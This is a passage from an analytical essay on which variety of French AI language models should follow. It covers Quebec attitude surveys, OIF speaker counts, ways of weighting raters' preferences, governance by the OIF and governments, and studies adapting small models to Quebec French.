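Most earlier surveys asked people which French was more beautiful or more correct. In *Pluricentric linguistic justice in Quebec* (2021), Oakes instead treated attitudes as moral positions. He presented French-speaking Quebecers with moral arguments about who should set and enforce norms, and measured their support for a norm made in Quebec. He then compared social groups and examined whether people's answers were related to how they said they spoke and how strongly they identified as Quebecers, Canadians and French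 speakers.

Remysen and Rheault summarise results that Oakes presented at a conference in 2018, very probably from the same survey. The 877 respondents, Quebecers aged 16 to 84, strongly supported a Quebec norm and firmly rejected France's. Support for the Quebec norm was strongest among the youngest and the best educated, and stronger outside Montreal than in the city. People born after 1977, when Quebec's language charter made French compulsory in much of public life, valued France's norm less than their elders did.

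Oakes's sample may have affected the strength of this result. Remysen and Rheault warn that research on Quebecers' attitudes has relied too much on students, young people and city dwellers, often because researchers recruit through their own networks. Too many educated people in the sample would exaggerate support for the Quebec norm, while too many Montrealers would understate it.

Answers also depend heavily on how a question is worded. The 2004 survey in which three-quarters of respondents wanted schools to teach "international French" also found that 92.7% considered local words a treasure to preserve. In an earlier study, 700 people said that Quebec words were legitimate but that schools should teach the French model. These answers are compatible if people want to keep their own words and want their children to have a widely accepted qualification.

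Support for a norm is also different from prestige. In *How pluricentric is the French language?*, Kircher (2012) compared how Quebecers of several language backgrounds regard Quebec and European French. She used a questionnaire and a matched-guise experiment, in which listeners rate recordings without knowing that they are hearing the same speaker more than once. Since the 1980s, Quebec French had gained in solidarity, which covers qualities such as warmth, but not in status, which covers qualities such as intelligence. The evidence on prestige is mixed, however, because other experiments found that Quebec listeners now take educated Quebecers as their models of good speech.

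Oakes's survey is good evidence that many Quebecers think it is fair for Quebec to set its own norm. It can't show that they are right, and Belgians or Ivorians might answer differently.

### Do people want the norm only because it dominates?

Speakers' wishes are an important part of the case for a common norm. But people sometimes lower their hopes to fit what they can get, and philosophers call the result an adaptive preference. Jon Elster illustrated the idea with the fable of the fox that decides the grapes it can't reach are sour. Likewise, a speaker who has no chance of seeing her own French in a dictionary may conclude that it doesn't belong there.

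Quebec provides unusually good evidence for this objection because researchers have studied opinion there since 1960. That year, the psychologist Wallace Lambert and his colleagues had Montreal students rate voices in English and French without telling them that the same bilingual people were speaking both. The students rated the speakers more highly in English, and the French-speaking students rated the French voices lower than the English-speaking students did. One French voice with an accent from France got far higher ratings than those with Quebec accents.

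Children learned this contempt with age. In later studies by the same group, French-speaking ten-year-olds did not rate French voices lower, but those aged twelve and older did. These studies compared French with English, so they are only indirect evidence about attitudes toward varieties of French.

Attitudes improved after Quebec's French speakers gained political and economic power. Remysen and Rheault compare two surveys, one with 700 respondents in 1983 and one with 2,200 in 2004. The table shows how many people in each survey agreed with the same statements.

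| Statement | 1983 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Local words are a treasure that Quebec must keep | 73.2% | 92.7% |
| Many Quebec words prevent communication with French speakers elsewhere | 73.2% | 44.2% |
| Quebec French should get rid of its English words | 79.0% | 60.3% |

Quebec's vocabulary can't have become that much easier for foreigners to understand in 21 years. More likely, its speakers had grown more confident. Ivorians who told PRESLAF that schools couldn't teach their local French may be in a similar position to Quebecers in the 1960s.

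There are good replies to this objection. A pupil who wants the norm because it will get her into university has judged her situation soundly, even if the situation is unfair. It would also be arrogant for a linguist in Paris or a developer in California to overrule what Africans say they want for their children. Morales-Gálvez and Riera-Gil give individual choices moral weight for much the same reason, that people can decide for themselves what is good. The preferences of 2004 also had causes, including nationalism and the language laws, so a history of outside influence alone can't discredit a preference.

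The objection still has some force, because wanting to learn a norm is little proof that someone accepts how it is defined. A mother in Abidjan can want her daughter to learn the French that universities accept, and also think that this French should include the words of educated Ivorians. Surveys with questions only about "standard" or "international" French don't separate these two views. Her answer is a reason to teach the norm well, but it doesn't justify letting France go on defining it alone.

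### Whom does a national standard leave out?

Replacing one standard from Paris with twenty national ones could recreate the problem within each country. The Quebecers whom listeners choose as models are educated people speaking carefully, so a Quebec standard based on them would still disadvantage a factory worker in Montreal. Remysen and Rheault also cite a study in which people in the countryside were more attached to the French of Radio-Canada, the public broadcaster, while people in cities more often identified with the speech of "ordinary people".

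Newcomers may not want the local norm. In Quebec in 2004, only half of English speakers and 37% of people whose mother tongue was neither French nor English wanted to speak Quebec French. For an immigrant from Morocco who already speaks French, the Quebec standard may be one more foreign norm to learn.

Indigenous peoples are the most serious case. Gosselin-Tapp, Raymond and colleagues (2026), in *French as a “Common Language” and the Recognition of Multiple Linguistic Sovereignties*, point out that Quebec has eleven Indigenous languages, including Cree, Innu-aimun and Inuktitut. Quebec justifies special protection for French on the grounds that it is the language of a national minority whose culture would disappear from Canada without it. The same argument applies just as strongly to each Indigenous nation, however few people speak its language, so twelve groups in Quebec, including French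 speakers, have equally valid claims.

Yet a 2022 law that strengthened French as Quebec's "official and common language" neglected to protect Indigenous languages. The Assembly of First Nations Quebec-Labrador says the law puts an extra burden on Indigenous people, despite some exemptions, such as those from college French requirements. Gosselin-Tapp and colleagues conclude that the idea of a single common language doesn't suit a society of several nations.

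Their argument is about the status of French, not which French Quebec should use. Adopting the Paris norm would not help a Cree speaker. But anyone who defends a Quebec norm on grounds of dignity and self-government has to accept the same reasoning from the Cree, which limits what Quebec may impose in the name of its own standard.

The objection doesn't justify a single standard either, because Parisian French also disadvantages workers and people from other regions, including people in France such as the journalist from Toulouse. A national standard at least gives people a closer authority to argue with. It would be better to set national norms but enforce them lightly. Public bodies would need a consistent written form for laws and examinations, but everyone else could depart from it without losing marks or jobs unless the departure caused real confusion.

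### French or African languages?

The last objection is that this effort goes into the wrong language. A patient in Kinshasa who needs a chatbot that understands Lingala gains little from one with better Congolese French. Most of the burden that the common norm places on a Wolof-speaking child in Dakar comes from having to learn French at all, and accepting *essencerie* in her essays would barely reduce it. More attractive local French could even make it easier for governments to keep neglecting the languages that most people speak.

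The history of French in Africa adds to the objection. In *Solidarity and/in Language*, the political theorist Yael Peled (2023) argues that English-speaking philosophers have neglected language partly because they see English as a neutral instrument. French has had a similar reputation as a universal language, but colonial rule brought it to most of Africa, and using an African variety of French does not change that history.

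Goh (2026), in *L'IAG face aux 'fractures'*, argues that generative AI models built mostly on Western text tend both to push African languages aside and to standardise French around a machine-like form. He offers this as a framework for research and has no measurements to support it. Still, his argument suggests that French speakers in Africa and speakers of African languages share the complaint that people elsewhere choose the text used to build the models.

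Togo has started with its own languages. In July 2026, at the AI for Good summit in Geneva, its government announced a project with Togo AI Lab, the African data-science platform Zindi and a Togolese company, Umbaji. The partners plan an open-source platform to collect at least 50 hours of checked speech and 6,000 pairs of translated sentences in each of 50 national languages, including Ewe and Kabyè, according to allAfrica's *Togo* (2026). Developers can then enter four competitions, with $40,000 in prizes, to build open models for speech recognition, speech synthesis and translation.

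The minister responsible, Cina Lawson, called language models essential public infrastructure, and one aim is to let people use digital public services in their own languages. The targets are modest. Researchers trained the small speech recogniser for Quebec French on 782 hours of recordings, more than fifteen times the 50 hours Togo plans for each language. Developers can start from models already trained on other languages, so 50 hours may achieve more than this comparison suggests, but all fifty languages are unlikely to have reliable tools soon.

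Still, Togo's priorities look right for a country where most people grow up speaking an African language. Where money is short, a government should put a first usable tool in Ewe ahead of a more local style of French, because digital services now exclude people who don't speak French. The balance is different in Abidjan, where many families speak French at home. For them, local French is no longer only a colonial inheritance, and telling them to focus on an ancestral language they may not speak would also be making the choice for them.

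The two kinds of work also overlap. If the translations in Togo's sentence pairs are in French, the official language, someone will have to choose which French to pair with the Ewe. If the translators wrote the way educated people in Lomé do, they would produce a record of Togolese French at almost no extra cost. If they followed a Parisian style guide, a farmer who asked in Ewe about a government form could get an answer translated from a French that nobody in his town uses.

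## Whose preferences should count, and who should decide?

Louise Mushikiwabo, the secretary-general of the OIF, writes in her preface to the organization's 2026 report on French that the language belongs to everyone who speaks it. If so, all its speakers have some claim to influence how a model writes it. A developer would still have to decide how much influence each person or country should have, and who counts as a speaker. The definition of a speaker can change which country has the most speakers.

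### Two counts of French speakers

For 2025, the OIF counts 348 million French speakers under its long-standing method and 396 million under a new one. Both totals include people with a limited command of French. They differ because the two methods count children, mostly in Africa, differently.

The old count includes native speakers of any age in France, Monaco and the French-speaking parts of Belgium, Switzerland and Canada. Elsewhere it generally starts at age ten. For many African countries, the figure is the population aged ten and over multiplied by the proportion who can read and write French. The old count therefore includes a three-year-old in Lyon but leaves out a nine-year-old in Abidjan who has had three years of lessons in French. The new count adds younger children in 30 countries where French is official or a language of teaching, starting at the age when schools begin to teach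 reading in French (six in Senegal, eight in the Democratic Republic of Congo).

The new count corrects an unfairness, but it probably goes too far. The report puts literacy in French at 37.5% in Senegal. The old count applies that rate to the 14 million people aged ten and over, which gives 5.3 million speakers. The new count applies it only to people aged 15 and over, which gives 4.4 million, and then adds all 4.1 million children aged 6 to 14, including those who have never been to school. The true figure is probably between the two totals.

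| Speakers in 2025, in millions | Old count | New count |
|---|---|---|
| France | 66.8 | 66.8 |
| DR Congo | 57.2 | 67.8 |
| Algeria | 15.6 | not given |
| Morocco | 13.9 | 18.7 |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 11.9 | 17.1 |
| Quebec | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| Senegal | 5.3 | 8.6 |

The new count makes the Democratic Republic of Congo the largest French-speaking country, just ahead of France. It also puts Africa's share of all speakers at 65%, compared with 52% in the old count's regional figures. Africa has a majority either way, but a developer who allocated votes by number of speakers would give it much more say under the new count.

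The OIF says the new method's main advantage is that it strengthens the geopolitical weight of the French-speaking world. That explains why the organisation would like a larger number, but it isn't evidence that the number is right. The older figures are uncertain too. The report's country table lists 11.9 million speakers for Côte d'Ivoire, while a worked example of the same method gives 16.2 million, a difference of more than half the number of French speakers in Quebec.

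Some past growth also came from better data. The demographer Richard Marcoux explains in the report that the world total of French speakers rose by 54 million between 2010 and 2014 mainly because researchers obtained European survey estimates of who could hold a conversation in French. This broad definition helps explain why the country table lists 14.5 million French speakers in Germany, more than in Côte d'Ivoire.

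### Five ways to share out the votes

The simplest rule gives each speaker one vote, so a person in Kinshasa counts as much as a person in Paris. But by the figures in the country table, Germans would have more say than Ivorians, although few Germans need French at work or in court. A developer could avoid this by counting only countries where French is part of daily life. The OIF identifies about forty, which have 275 million speakers under the old count. Small communities would still lose nearly every vote in which they disagreed with the rest. Switzerland's 6 million French speakers, for example, are less than 2% of the world total.

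Another rule would count only first-language speakers. People who speak nothing but French can't switch to another language when a model misunderstands them, so they arguably have the most at stake. But only about 90 million people speak French as a first language, so the rule would exclude about three-quarters of all speakers. People in France would hold most of the remaining votes. The rule would give a vote to a retired Parisian who had never used a chatbot but not to a girl in Dakar who speaks Wolof at home and takes her exams in French.

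Giving each country an equal vote would protect small communities, and it makes some sense because countries have the courts, schools and ministries that a model needs to know about. It would also make one of Monaco's 37,000 French speakers count for as much as 1,500 in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The OIF applies a similar principle to the scientific council that has advised its language observatory since 2025. Each of twelve world regions has one seat, so Oceania, with 0.7 million speakers, has the same representation as Central Africa, with 80 million. This is sensible for academics whose job is to contribute knowledge of their regions, but it would be a poor way to count preferences.

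Developers would probably find it easiest to count the preferences of actual users, since they already have records of how people use their models. Users are also the people the answers affect. But the number of users in a country depends on internet access, income and how well the model already works there. If people in Douala stopped using a voice assistant because it kept mishearing them, their preferences would no longer count towards fixing the problem. The model would improve mainly for people it already served well.

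The widest rule counts everyone the model affects, even people who never use it. In Africa, this would include many people who speak no French. The OIF cites a study of 22 African countries by the OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet. Only 20% of people in these countries speak French, but 73% of websites are in French and 4% in local languages. Schools in French-speaking Africa teach fewer than 20% of pupils in their mother tongue, according to a UNESCO figure in allAfrica's *Afrique* (2026).

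Suppose an official in Senegal uses a model to write a letter refusing a farmer a grant. The farmer speaks only Wolof, but the letter affects him more than it affects the official. This is a good reason to ask him whether the ministry should send such letters in French at all, but not which French word for "grant" he prefers. A rule that counts the preferences of everyone affected also has no obvious limit, because a widely used model affects nearly everyone a little.

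Where a vote can settle the question, giving equal weight to each speaker in countries where French is part of daily life seems the fairest starting point, since it excludes the fewest people with a serious stake. A developer would have to update each country's share of the vote regularly as its number of speakers changes. The OIF expects 590 million speakers by 2050, nine in ten of them in Africa.

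### The same opinions, three results

The choice of rule can reverse a result even when nobody changes their mind. The numbers of speakers below come from the OIF's old count and cover the forty or so countries where French is part of daily life. The levels of support for answer A and the shares of raters are invented.

| Region | Speakers, in millions | Share of speakers | Support for A | Share of raters |
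|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 80.2 | 29% | 80% | 80% |
| Americas | 17.1 | 6% | 60% | 10% |
| North Africa | 38.3 | 14% | 40% | 5% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 138.7 | 50% | 30% | 5% |

To find the overall support, multiply each region's support by its weight, add the results and divide by the sum of the weights. Weighting by speakers gives:

(0.29 × 80 + 0.06 × 60 + 0.14 × 40 + 0.50 × 30) / 0.99 ≈ 48%

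The weights add up to 0.99 because of rounding and because the table leaves out a few small Pacific territories. If the four regions count equally, support is (80 + 60 + 40 + 30) / 4 = 52.5%. If the developer simply counts the raters it happened to hire, support is:

0.80 × 80 + 0.10 × 60 + 0.05 × 40 + 0.05 × 30 = 73.5%

Answer A therefore loses narrowly under the first rule, wins narrowly under the second and wins easily among the raters. The first two results reflect a population split almost in half, so neither gives the developer much of a mandate. The third suggests a large majority that doesn't exist in the population, and preference tuning could then turn that apparent majority into nearly uniform output, as in the Bradley–Terry example.

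A developer who knows where its raters live can correct the imbalance by giving each rater a weight equal to their region's share of speakers divided by its share of raters. The weight is 0.29 / 0.80, or about 0.36, for Europe and 0.50 / 0.05, or 10, for sub-Saharan Africa. Each African rater counts about 28 times as much as a European one, and overall support returns to 48%.

The correction makes the result much less precise. A standard formula estimates how many equally weighted raters would give the same precision, where w is the weight of each rater:

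effective number = (Σw)² / Σw²

A pool of 1,000 raters in the proportions above has an effective sample size of only about 180. Fifty people would represent all of sub-Saharan Africa, and no formula can recover the opinions of people in Dakar if most of the fifty live in Kinshasa. Even a perfect regional sample could hide differences between countries, because the Democratic Republic of Congo has about 40% of the region's speakers.

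### When averaging is the wrong method

Voting cannot settle questions of local fact. An explanation of how examiners in France calculate the final mark would be wrong for a pupil in Dakar, even if most raters preferred it. The right source is the Senegalese education ministry, regardless of how many French speakers live in Europe.

Local words need a different approach from facts, but a worldwide vote is no better for them. The choice should follow the usage of the people who will write and read the text. A vote would always impose the majority's *soixante-dix* on Geneva. A model that used both *septante* and *soixante-dix* in one letter, as weaker models did with Portuguese, would satisfy nobody. People in Kinshasa lose nothing when one Genevan writes *septante* to another, so they have little claim to a vote on it.

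On moral questions, an average can describe a view that hardly anyone holds. Suppose half of French speakers rate euthanasia at 2 on a scale from 1 (never justified) to 10 (always justified), and the other half rate it at 9. A model that matched the average of 5.5 would express mild uncertainty, which represents neither half. It would do better to explain that people disagree and why.

Majority approval also does not justify contempt for a minority. If 73% of raters enjoyed a joke about Ivorian accents, that would not make it acceptable to tell the joke to an Ivorian user.

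Weighted preferences are therefore useful for a smaller set of questions, those where people in many countries receive the same answer and no local fact determines what it should be. Examples are how formal a reply should be when the user's country is unknown, and how bluntly the model should criticise a business plan.

### Companies, governments and academies

Developers currently make most of these decisions. Henri Eli Monceau, who represents the OIF at the United Nations in Geneva and Vienna, writes in the OIF's report that dominant technology companies have an almost sovereign role in digital public life, without any public deliberation. A company has a right to choose its product's style, and dissatisfied customers can leave, but leaving achieves little if the alternatives have the same tilt towards France. The company also can't claim that its model writes as French speakers prefer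 if it has asked only some of them.

Governments have a stronger claim to speak about their own laws, examinations and official terms. Even an undemocratic government is the right source for the date of a school exam. African governments have also begun to take part directly in international AI discussions. Côte d'Ivoire's digital minister, Djibril Ouattara, led a delegation to the United Nations' first global dialogue on AI governance in Geneva in July 2026, according to allAfrica's *Cote d'Ivoire* (2026). Six French-speaking African countries have adopted common guidelines for ethical AI, which AI4D's *Six French-speaking African countries adopt a common framework* presents as a "structured voice" for the region in global debates. This cooperation partly answers Klinkenberg's complaint that French-speaking communities deal with one another mainly through Paris.

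Governments usually want more French from AI companies but say little about which French. For example, a model that wrote only Parisian French could satisfy both Côte d'Ivoire's culture minister and Canada's prime minister. The culture minister, Françoise Remarck, has called for AI to serve "Francophone cultural sovereignty", according to a notice from her ministry, *Minister Françoise Remarck advocates for artificial intelligence to serve Francophone cultural sovereignty* (2026). The prime minister, Mark Carney, promised in November to defend French against pressure from technology giants and from the United States, as Robertson (2026) reported in *Sommet de la Francophonie*.

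A government's authority is weakest on values. A minister can state the law on headscarves but can't speak for what every citizen thinks of it. Some governments would like a model to present official policy as the nation's view.

Academies and language offices offer expertise, but they have no mandate outside their own countries. Quebec's language office has a legal mandate from an elected parliament, while the Académie française chooses its own members. A developer who consulted the best-established bodies would hear mostly from Paris and Quebec City, with very little from Africa. French-language policy bodies have an international network, OPALE, but its president also heads France's language office.

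### What the Francophonie organisation can do

The OIF might seem the natural body to decide, because it brings together governments from every part of the French-speaking world. It has had some influence on international rules. Its contribution to the United Nations' Global Digital Compact (OIF, 2023) aimed to reflect its members' diverse views in a balanced way and to promote multilingualism. Monceau credits the OIF and other groups with the inclusion of cultural and linguistic diversity in the final 2024 text, although the compact is not binding.

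In comments on a later United Nations draft, the OIF asked for guaranteed transparency about the linguistic and cultural diversity of the data behind digital tools. This would be useful, since nobody can correct an imbalance without knowing about it. But a company could comply by reporting only that 2% of its training text was in French. To show which French-speaking countries were represented, it would also have to report where the text and the raters came from.

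Monceau goes further and proposes a binding international instrument modelled on UNESCO's 2005 convention on cultural diversity. He observes that no existing rule clearly requires the protection of linguistic diversity in AI. Under the instrument, any company that offered generative AI in a territory would have to include the Indigenous and vernacular languages spoken there in its training data and disclose its use of synthetic data, meaning data generated by other models. Governments could favour open-source software when they buy technology.

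The language requirement would be hard to meet in a country like Cameroon, which has 273 Indigenous languages. Google might manage it more easily than a small company in Yaoundé, so the rule could strengthen the firms it was meant to restrain. The rule would also do little for varieties of French, because a company could add text in Wolof and Lingala and still take all its French from Paris. The proposal is Monceau's contribution to a report, and the member governments have not turned it into a treaty.

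They have mostly held discussions instead. The OIF organised its first Forum on Digital Governance in Geneva in 2026. *La Francophonie Convenes First Digital Governance Forum* (Whitehead, 2026) describes the forum as adding a language-based layer to African AI policy. The heads of state and government then met for a summit in Phnom Penh, Cambodia, on 15 and 16 November.

The summit produced a declaration, a resolution and an appeal, but no treaty. The OIF's *Déclaration de Phnom Penh* (2026) demands that humans remain at the centre of AI, and stresses that data from the French-speaking world is strategically important for AI that represents that world's diversity. The OIF's *Appel de Phnom Penh* (2026), which mainly concerns cultural heritage, expresses fear that digital technology will make languages and cultures more uniform. The governments also want a stronger French-speaking voice in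 digital governance before a summit on AI in Geneva in 2027, according to the OIF's *Clôture du 20e Sommet de la Francophonie à Phnom Penh*.

These aims are reasonable, but the clause on data doesn't specify whether "representative" means reflecting the diversity of French by speaker, by country or by region. These choices lead to the different results calculated above.

The summit also showed how hard it is for the OIF to settle a dispute. Its members could not agree on a candidate for secretary-general or on whether to hold a vote. As a compromise, they extended Mushikiwabo's term by twelve months so that an election could take place in 2027. Xinhua's *Francophonie Summit wraps up in Cambodia, adopts 3 key outcome documents* (2026) reports that 81 member states and governments sent delegations. An organisation that needs agreement among so many governments is unlikely to rule on whether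 a word like *chicotter* is acceptable in a school report.

The OIF's membership is also a poor guide to who speaks French. Cambodia, which now chairs the summit, has 29,000 French speakers, or 0.16% of its population. Algeria has 15.6 million and is not a member. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger, which all have military governments, have about 14.3 million French speakers between them under the old count. They formally left in mid-September 2025, even though the OIF had decided in June 2024 to favour dialogue over systematic suspension after a country's break with democracy, according to its *Résolution sur les situations de crise, de sortie de crise* (2026).

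If a developer used the OIF's membership list to decide whose preferences counted, a teacher in Bamako would lose her say because her government left the organisation, even though she still speaks French and had no vote on the decision. The OIF can speak for its member governments when they agree, but it has no mandate to speak for every user of French. It is well placed to press companies for information and to pay for shared data.

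### Asking speakers directly

The computer scientist François Yvon, who wrote the section on language models in the OIF's report, suggests involving speakers in creating tests. His two examples are Aya, a project by the research laboratory Cohere Labs that enlists language communities to evaluate multilingual models, and compar:IA, the French government's site for comparing models. Both collect judgements directly from speakers rather than through an academy or a ministry. But volunteers are seldom typical, and compar:IA doesn't record where its voters live.

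A panel would avoid some of these problems. A developer could draw 300 people by lot from among those who use French in Abidjan, pay them, and ask them to judge real sentences. If the sample was truly random, the share answering yes to a yes-or-no question would usually be within about six percentage points of the share in the whole group. The wording would matter a great deal, because PRESLAF suggests that people asked whether "Ivorian French" is correct may defend the school norm. It would be better to ask whether they would accept a particular sentence in a letter from their child's school. Panel members could also discuss their answers before voting, so that a court clerk and a market trader, for example, would have to explain to each other what sounded wrong.

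Such a panel would have a better claim to speak about usage in Abidjan than the developer, the Académie française or the OIF. Its answers would still depend on who chose the questions, and the developer could ignore answers it didn't like. Publishing the questions and results, with reasons for any departure from the results, would make it harder for the developer to ignore them unnoticed.

Speakers who contribute text or recordings also have an interest in how their contributions are used. Yvon argues that data collection should benefit communities and not deprive them of their language or culture. In Mali, a project used AI and machine translation to produce more than 140 children's books in Bambara in less than a year, allAfrica reports. Families who speak Bambara can read these books, which is a more tangible benefit than a slightly better score for a foreign company's model.

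A panel in Abidjan could not decide what sounds right in Dakar, and its authority over usage would not extend to moral questions. If its members split 60 to 40 over religious dress in schools, a model could report the split but could not accurately present either view as the single Ivorian opinion.

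## Can one model serve several norms, and which should be the default?

A panel in Abidjan could settle what sounds right there, but a developer would still have to apply its judgments in a model that people in Montreal and Geneva also use. This is technically feasible, since the stronger models in the Portuguese test switched between Brazilian and European usage when the prompt told them to. It is harder to know which norm a user wants, and to decide what the model should do when it can't tell. The best default probably differs between wording and facts. A model can safely adopt a user's local wording based on small clues, but when the facts depend on the country, it should say which country's rules it is describing, or ask which country the user means.

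### Five ways to adapt a model

The simplest signal is a locale setting. A phone or browser attaches a language tag such as fr-CA to its requests, and an application can pass this tag to the model in the hidden text that comes before the user's message. The tag helps only if the model can already write Canadian French and has learned to connect the tag with it.

Platzgummer, McCrae and Ahmadi (2026), in *Versteasch du mi?*, point out that such codes can't identify a region within a country. They also warn that a variety with no code is almost invisible to language technology, because nobody can easily track how much of it a dataset contains. Many people never change their phone's default language setting, so fr-FR is weak evidence that someone lives in France.

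An instruction in the prompt can specify exactly which forms to use. "Use *septante* but *quatre-vingts*" leaves little room for error, while "Write for parents in Geneva" leaves the model to work out what that involves. But the model can only draw on what it has learned. Telling it to answer as a Senegalese teacher won't teach it how examiners in Senegal mark the BFEM.

Retrieval can supply the missing facts. The application searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question, adds the best ones to the prompt, and tells the model to answer from them. For the BFEM, the collection would need the Senegalese ministry's current rules. The application also needs to include the country in the search, since a general search for how the *brevet* works is likely to return pages about France.

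Continued pretraining changes the model itself. The developer trains a finished model further on local text, still by having it predict the next word. This can teach vocabulary, idioms and some facts, though the facts go out of date. It may also shift the model's opinions towards those in the text, whether or not the developer wants that.

The last method is to train a separate reward model for each community. In the earlier example of preference tuning, 80% of raters in France preferred answer A, but only 10% of raters elsewhere did. A single reward combined their votes, and the model ended up producing A about 99% of the time for everyone. With separate rewards, the odds of A would start at 4 to 1 for France and 1 to 9 for the other countries. With the same penalty of 0.2, tuning would raise both to the fifth power:

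France: 4⁵ = 1,024 to 1 in favour of A

Elsewhere: 9⁵ = 59,049 to 1 in favour of B

Each group would now get the answer most of its members prefer. But a fifth of the raters in France preferred B, and they would almost never see it. Separate rewards therefore keep a larger country's preferences from overriding a smaller one's, but they make the output within each country more uniform. A higher penalty would reduce this uniformity. The developer also needs to know each rater's country, which rules out the votes from compar:IA.

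| Method | What it needs | Form | Knowledge | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locale tag | An accurate setting | Helps if the model knows the variety | Identifies the country, adds no facts | Little reliable effect |
| Instruction | Someone who knows what to ask for | Often a strong effect | Only what the model has already learned | Can change them, with a risk of stereotypes |
| Retrieval | Current local documents and the user's country | Can supply official terms | The strongest effect | Can supply laws and polls to report |
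| Continued pretraining | Millions of words of local text | Idioms and perhaps style | Some, but it ages | Hard to predict |
| Separate reward models | Raters in each country and varied answers to compare | Strong effect | Little effect | Strong effect |

These methods can work together. A school service in Dakar could use an instruction to set the wording and retrieval to supply the exam rules, without retraining the model.

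### The first experiment with Quebec French

Continued pretraining is the only one of these methods that researchers have tested in detail on a variety of French. *Low-Resource Dialect Adaptation of Large Language Models* describes three small models that a team in Montreal and Quebec City trained on 86.6 million tokens from Quebec. About 60% of the text was formal: books from 1800 to 1960, Wikipedia articles about Quebec and news from *Le Soleil*. The rest came from forums, online comments and interview transcripts.

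The team used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original model and trains a small set of added numbers, here less than 1% of the total. This let them train on one or two older graphics processors. The table shows the change in scores after six passes through the text. The scores are macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives each possible answer equal weight, so a model can't score well by always choosing the most common one.

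| Model | Four Quebec tests, average | Four general French tests, average | Reading comprehension alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| CroissantLLM 1.35B | +4.5 | +3.5 | −18.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | +1.2 | −8.0 | −11.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.7 | +13.0 | −2.0 |

The scores are too low to give much support to the paper's conclusion that a small corpus can teach a model a regional variety, provided the model is large enough to keep what it had already learned. On the ten-option test of Quebec phrases, the best of the adapted models scored 8.9, while random guessing would score about 10. Llama 3.1 8B scored 32.4 on the grammar pairs both before and after training, the same score a model would get by always choosing the same option.

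CroissantLLM's average gain came entirely from one test, in which it judged whether sentences were acceptable. Its score on that test rose from 27 to 46, but accepting every sentence would have scored 41. The model got worse on both tests of Quebec vocabulary. The training may have changed how these models responded to test questions more than what they knew about Quebec.

The other two models made little or no progress on the acceptability test. The researchers suggest this is because the test counts common Quebec mistakes as wrong, and the forum posts in the training text probably contained many of them.

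### A larger and better controlled study

In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, three members of the team (Khan, Khoury and Kosseim, 2026) later ran a more careful experiment. They adapted nine models from three families, ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each model on 30 million tokens from the same Quebec collection, so the amount of text couldn't explain differences between the models. They paired tests of Quebec grammar and idioms with similar tests of standard French.

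It also scored answers by the probability the model assigned to each option. Llama 3.1 8B scored 35.9 on the Quebec phrases before any adaptation, compared with 5.8 in the first study. The change in scoring probably explains most of that difference, which is far larger than any gain from training in either study.

The next table shows results for six of the nine models. One version of each model was trained only on formal Quebec text and another only on informal text.

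| Model | Quebec phrases, before | Change after formal text | Change after informal text | Metropolitan phrases, change after informal text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CroissantLLM 1.35B | 27.5 | +8.2 | +0.7 | +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 30.2 | +1.5 | −3.4 | +4.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.0 | +0.1 | −6.1 | +3.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33.7 | +1.5 | −3.8 | +6.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.9 | −1.4 | −3.3 | +5.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 39.1 | −2.2 | −7.8 | +6.5 |

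CroissantLLM, the weakest model at the start, gained 8.2 points from formal text. No other model gained more than 1.5, and the two strongest got worse. Without adaptation, the largest model still beat every adapted one. Khan and colleagues conclude that weak models benefit most, although this pattern depends heavily on CroissantLLM. They also used a single LoRA setting, which may have been too weak for the larger models to learn much.

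After training on informal Quebec text from forums and comments, eight of the nine models got worse at understanding Quebec phrases, while all nine got better at understanding metropolitan ones. A developer who tested such a model only on standard French would see the score rise and might conclude that the training had worked.

The choice of text mattered more than the amount. Removing the old books from the mixed collection lowered CroissantLLM's score on Quebec phrases from 33.7 to 28.3. Removing Wikipedia, which was twice as large as the books, made no difference, and doubling the training from 30 to 60 million tokens added only 0.1 points. Khan and colleagues suggest that the books contain the traditional expressions in the test. This is plausible because many of the test phrases came from dictionaries of sayings, but it also means that the gain is poor evidence of how well the model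 would understand young people in Montreal.

CroissantLLM's reading comprehension score fell from 56.2 to 37.7 after training on formal text. The test has only 178 yes-or-no questions, and guessing would score about 50, so the model was weak at this task even before that training. Training on a half-formal, half-informal Quebec mixture gave a score of 40.8, and replacing half of that mixture with standard French raised it to 50.1 without lowering the idiom score. But the model then did worse at judging whether film reviews were positive, and the average over four general tests did not reveal either change.

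Perplexity was misleading too. The version trained without the old books had by far the lowest perplexity on unseen Quebec text but the worst idiom score in that comparison. Ordinary text is easier to predict than literary text, so a model can lower its perplexity without learning any regional vocabulary.

Neither study tested whether the models would write Quebec French. The best large models already understand Quebec idioms well, and training them on another few million words would probably add little to that understanding. Adaptation looks more useful for small models that people run on their own computers, but even then the developer should test the unadapted model first.

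### Guessing where someone is from

All five methods depend on knowing which norm to apply. A user's name is poor evidence of this, though a model may guess from it or from the user's spelling. Someone called Aminata Diop may be preparing for the BFEM in Dakar, or for the *brevet* in Lyon, where she was born. If she is in Lyon and the model assumes Dakar, she gets help with the wrong exam and is reminded that others see her as foreign.

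What the user writes about the task is better evidence. A pupil who mentions the BFEM has nearly settled which school system she is in, whatever her name is. *Septante* points to Switzerland or Belgium but doesn't distinguish between them, so a model can use it to choose numerals but not to decide which country's law applies. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, says Claude should avoid "unfounded assumptions" about a user's age based on indirect or inconclusive information. The same caution makes sense for nationality.

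A model that correctly identifies a user as Ivorian can still caricature them by replying with slang that no bank clerk in Abidjan would use. *Low-Resource Dialect Adaptation of Large Language Models* warns that training on Quebec slang can strengthen stereotypes about the class or region of people who use it. The paper's own data leans towards younger people in cities who write online, and includes few Indigenous people, immigrants or older rural speakers.

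People who write in a dialect may also get worse service for technical reasons. According to Platzgummer and colleagues, a tokeniser may break a single dialect word into five or six fragments. The extra fragments raise the cost of a conversation and make it reach the model's length limit sooner. This affects someone who writes in Nouchi, which has unusual and variable spellings, far more than someone who writes standard French with a few Senegalese words.

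### When naming a dialect makes matters worse

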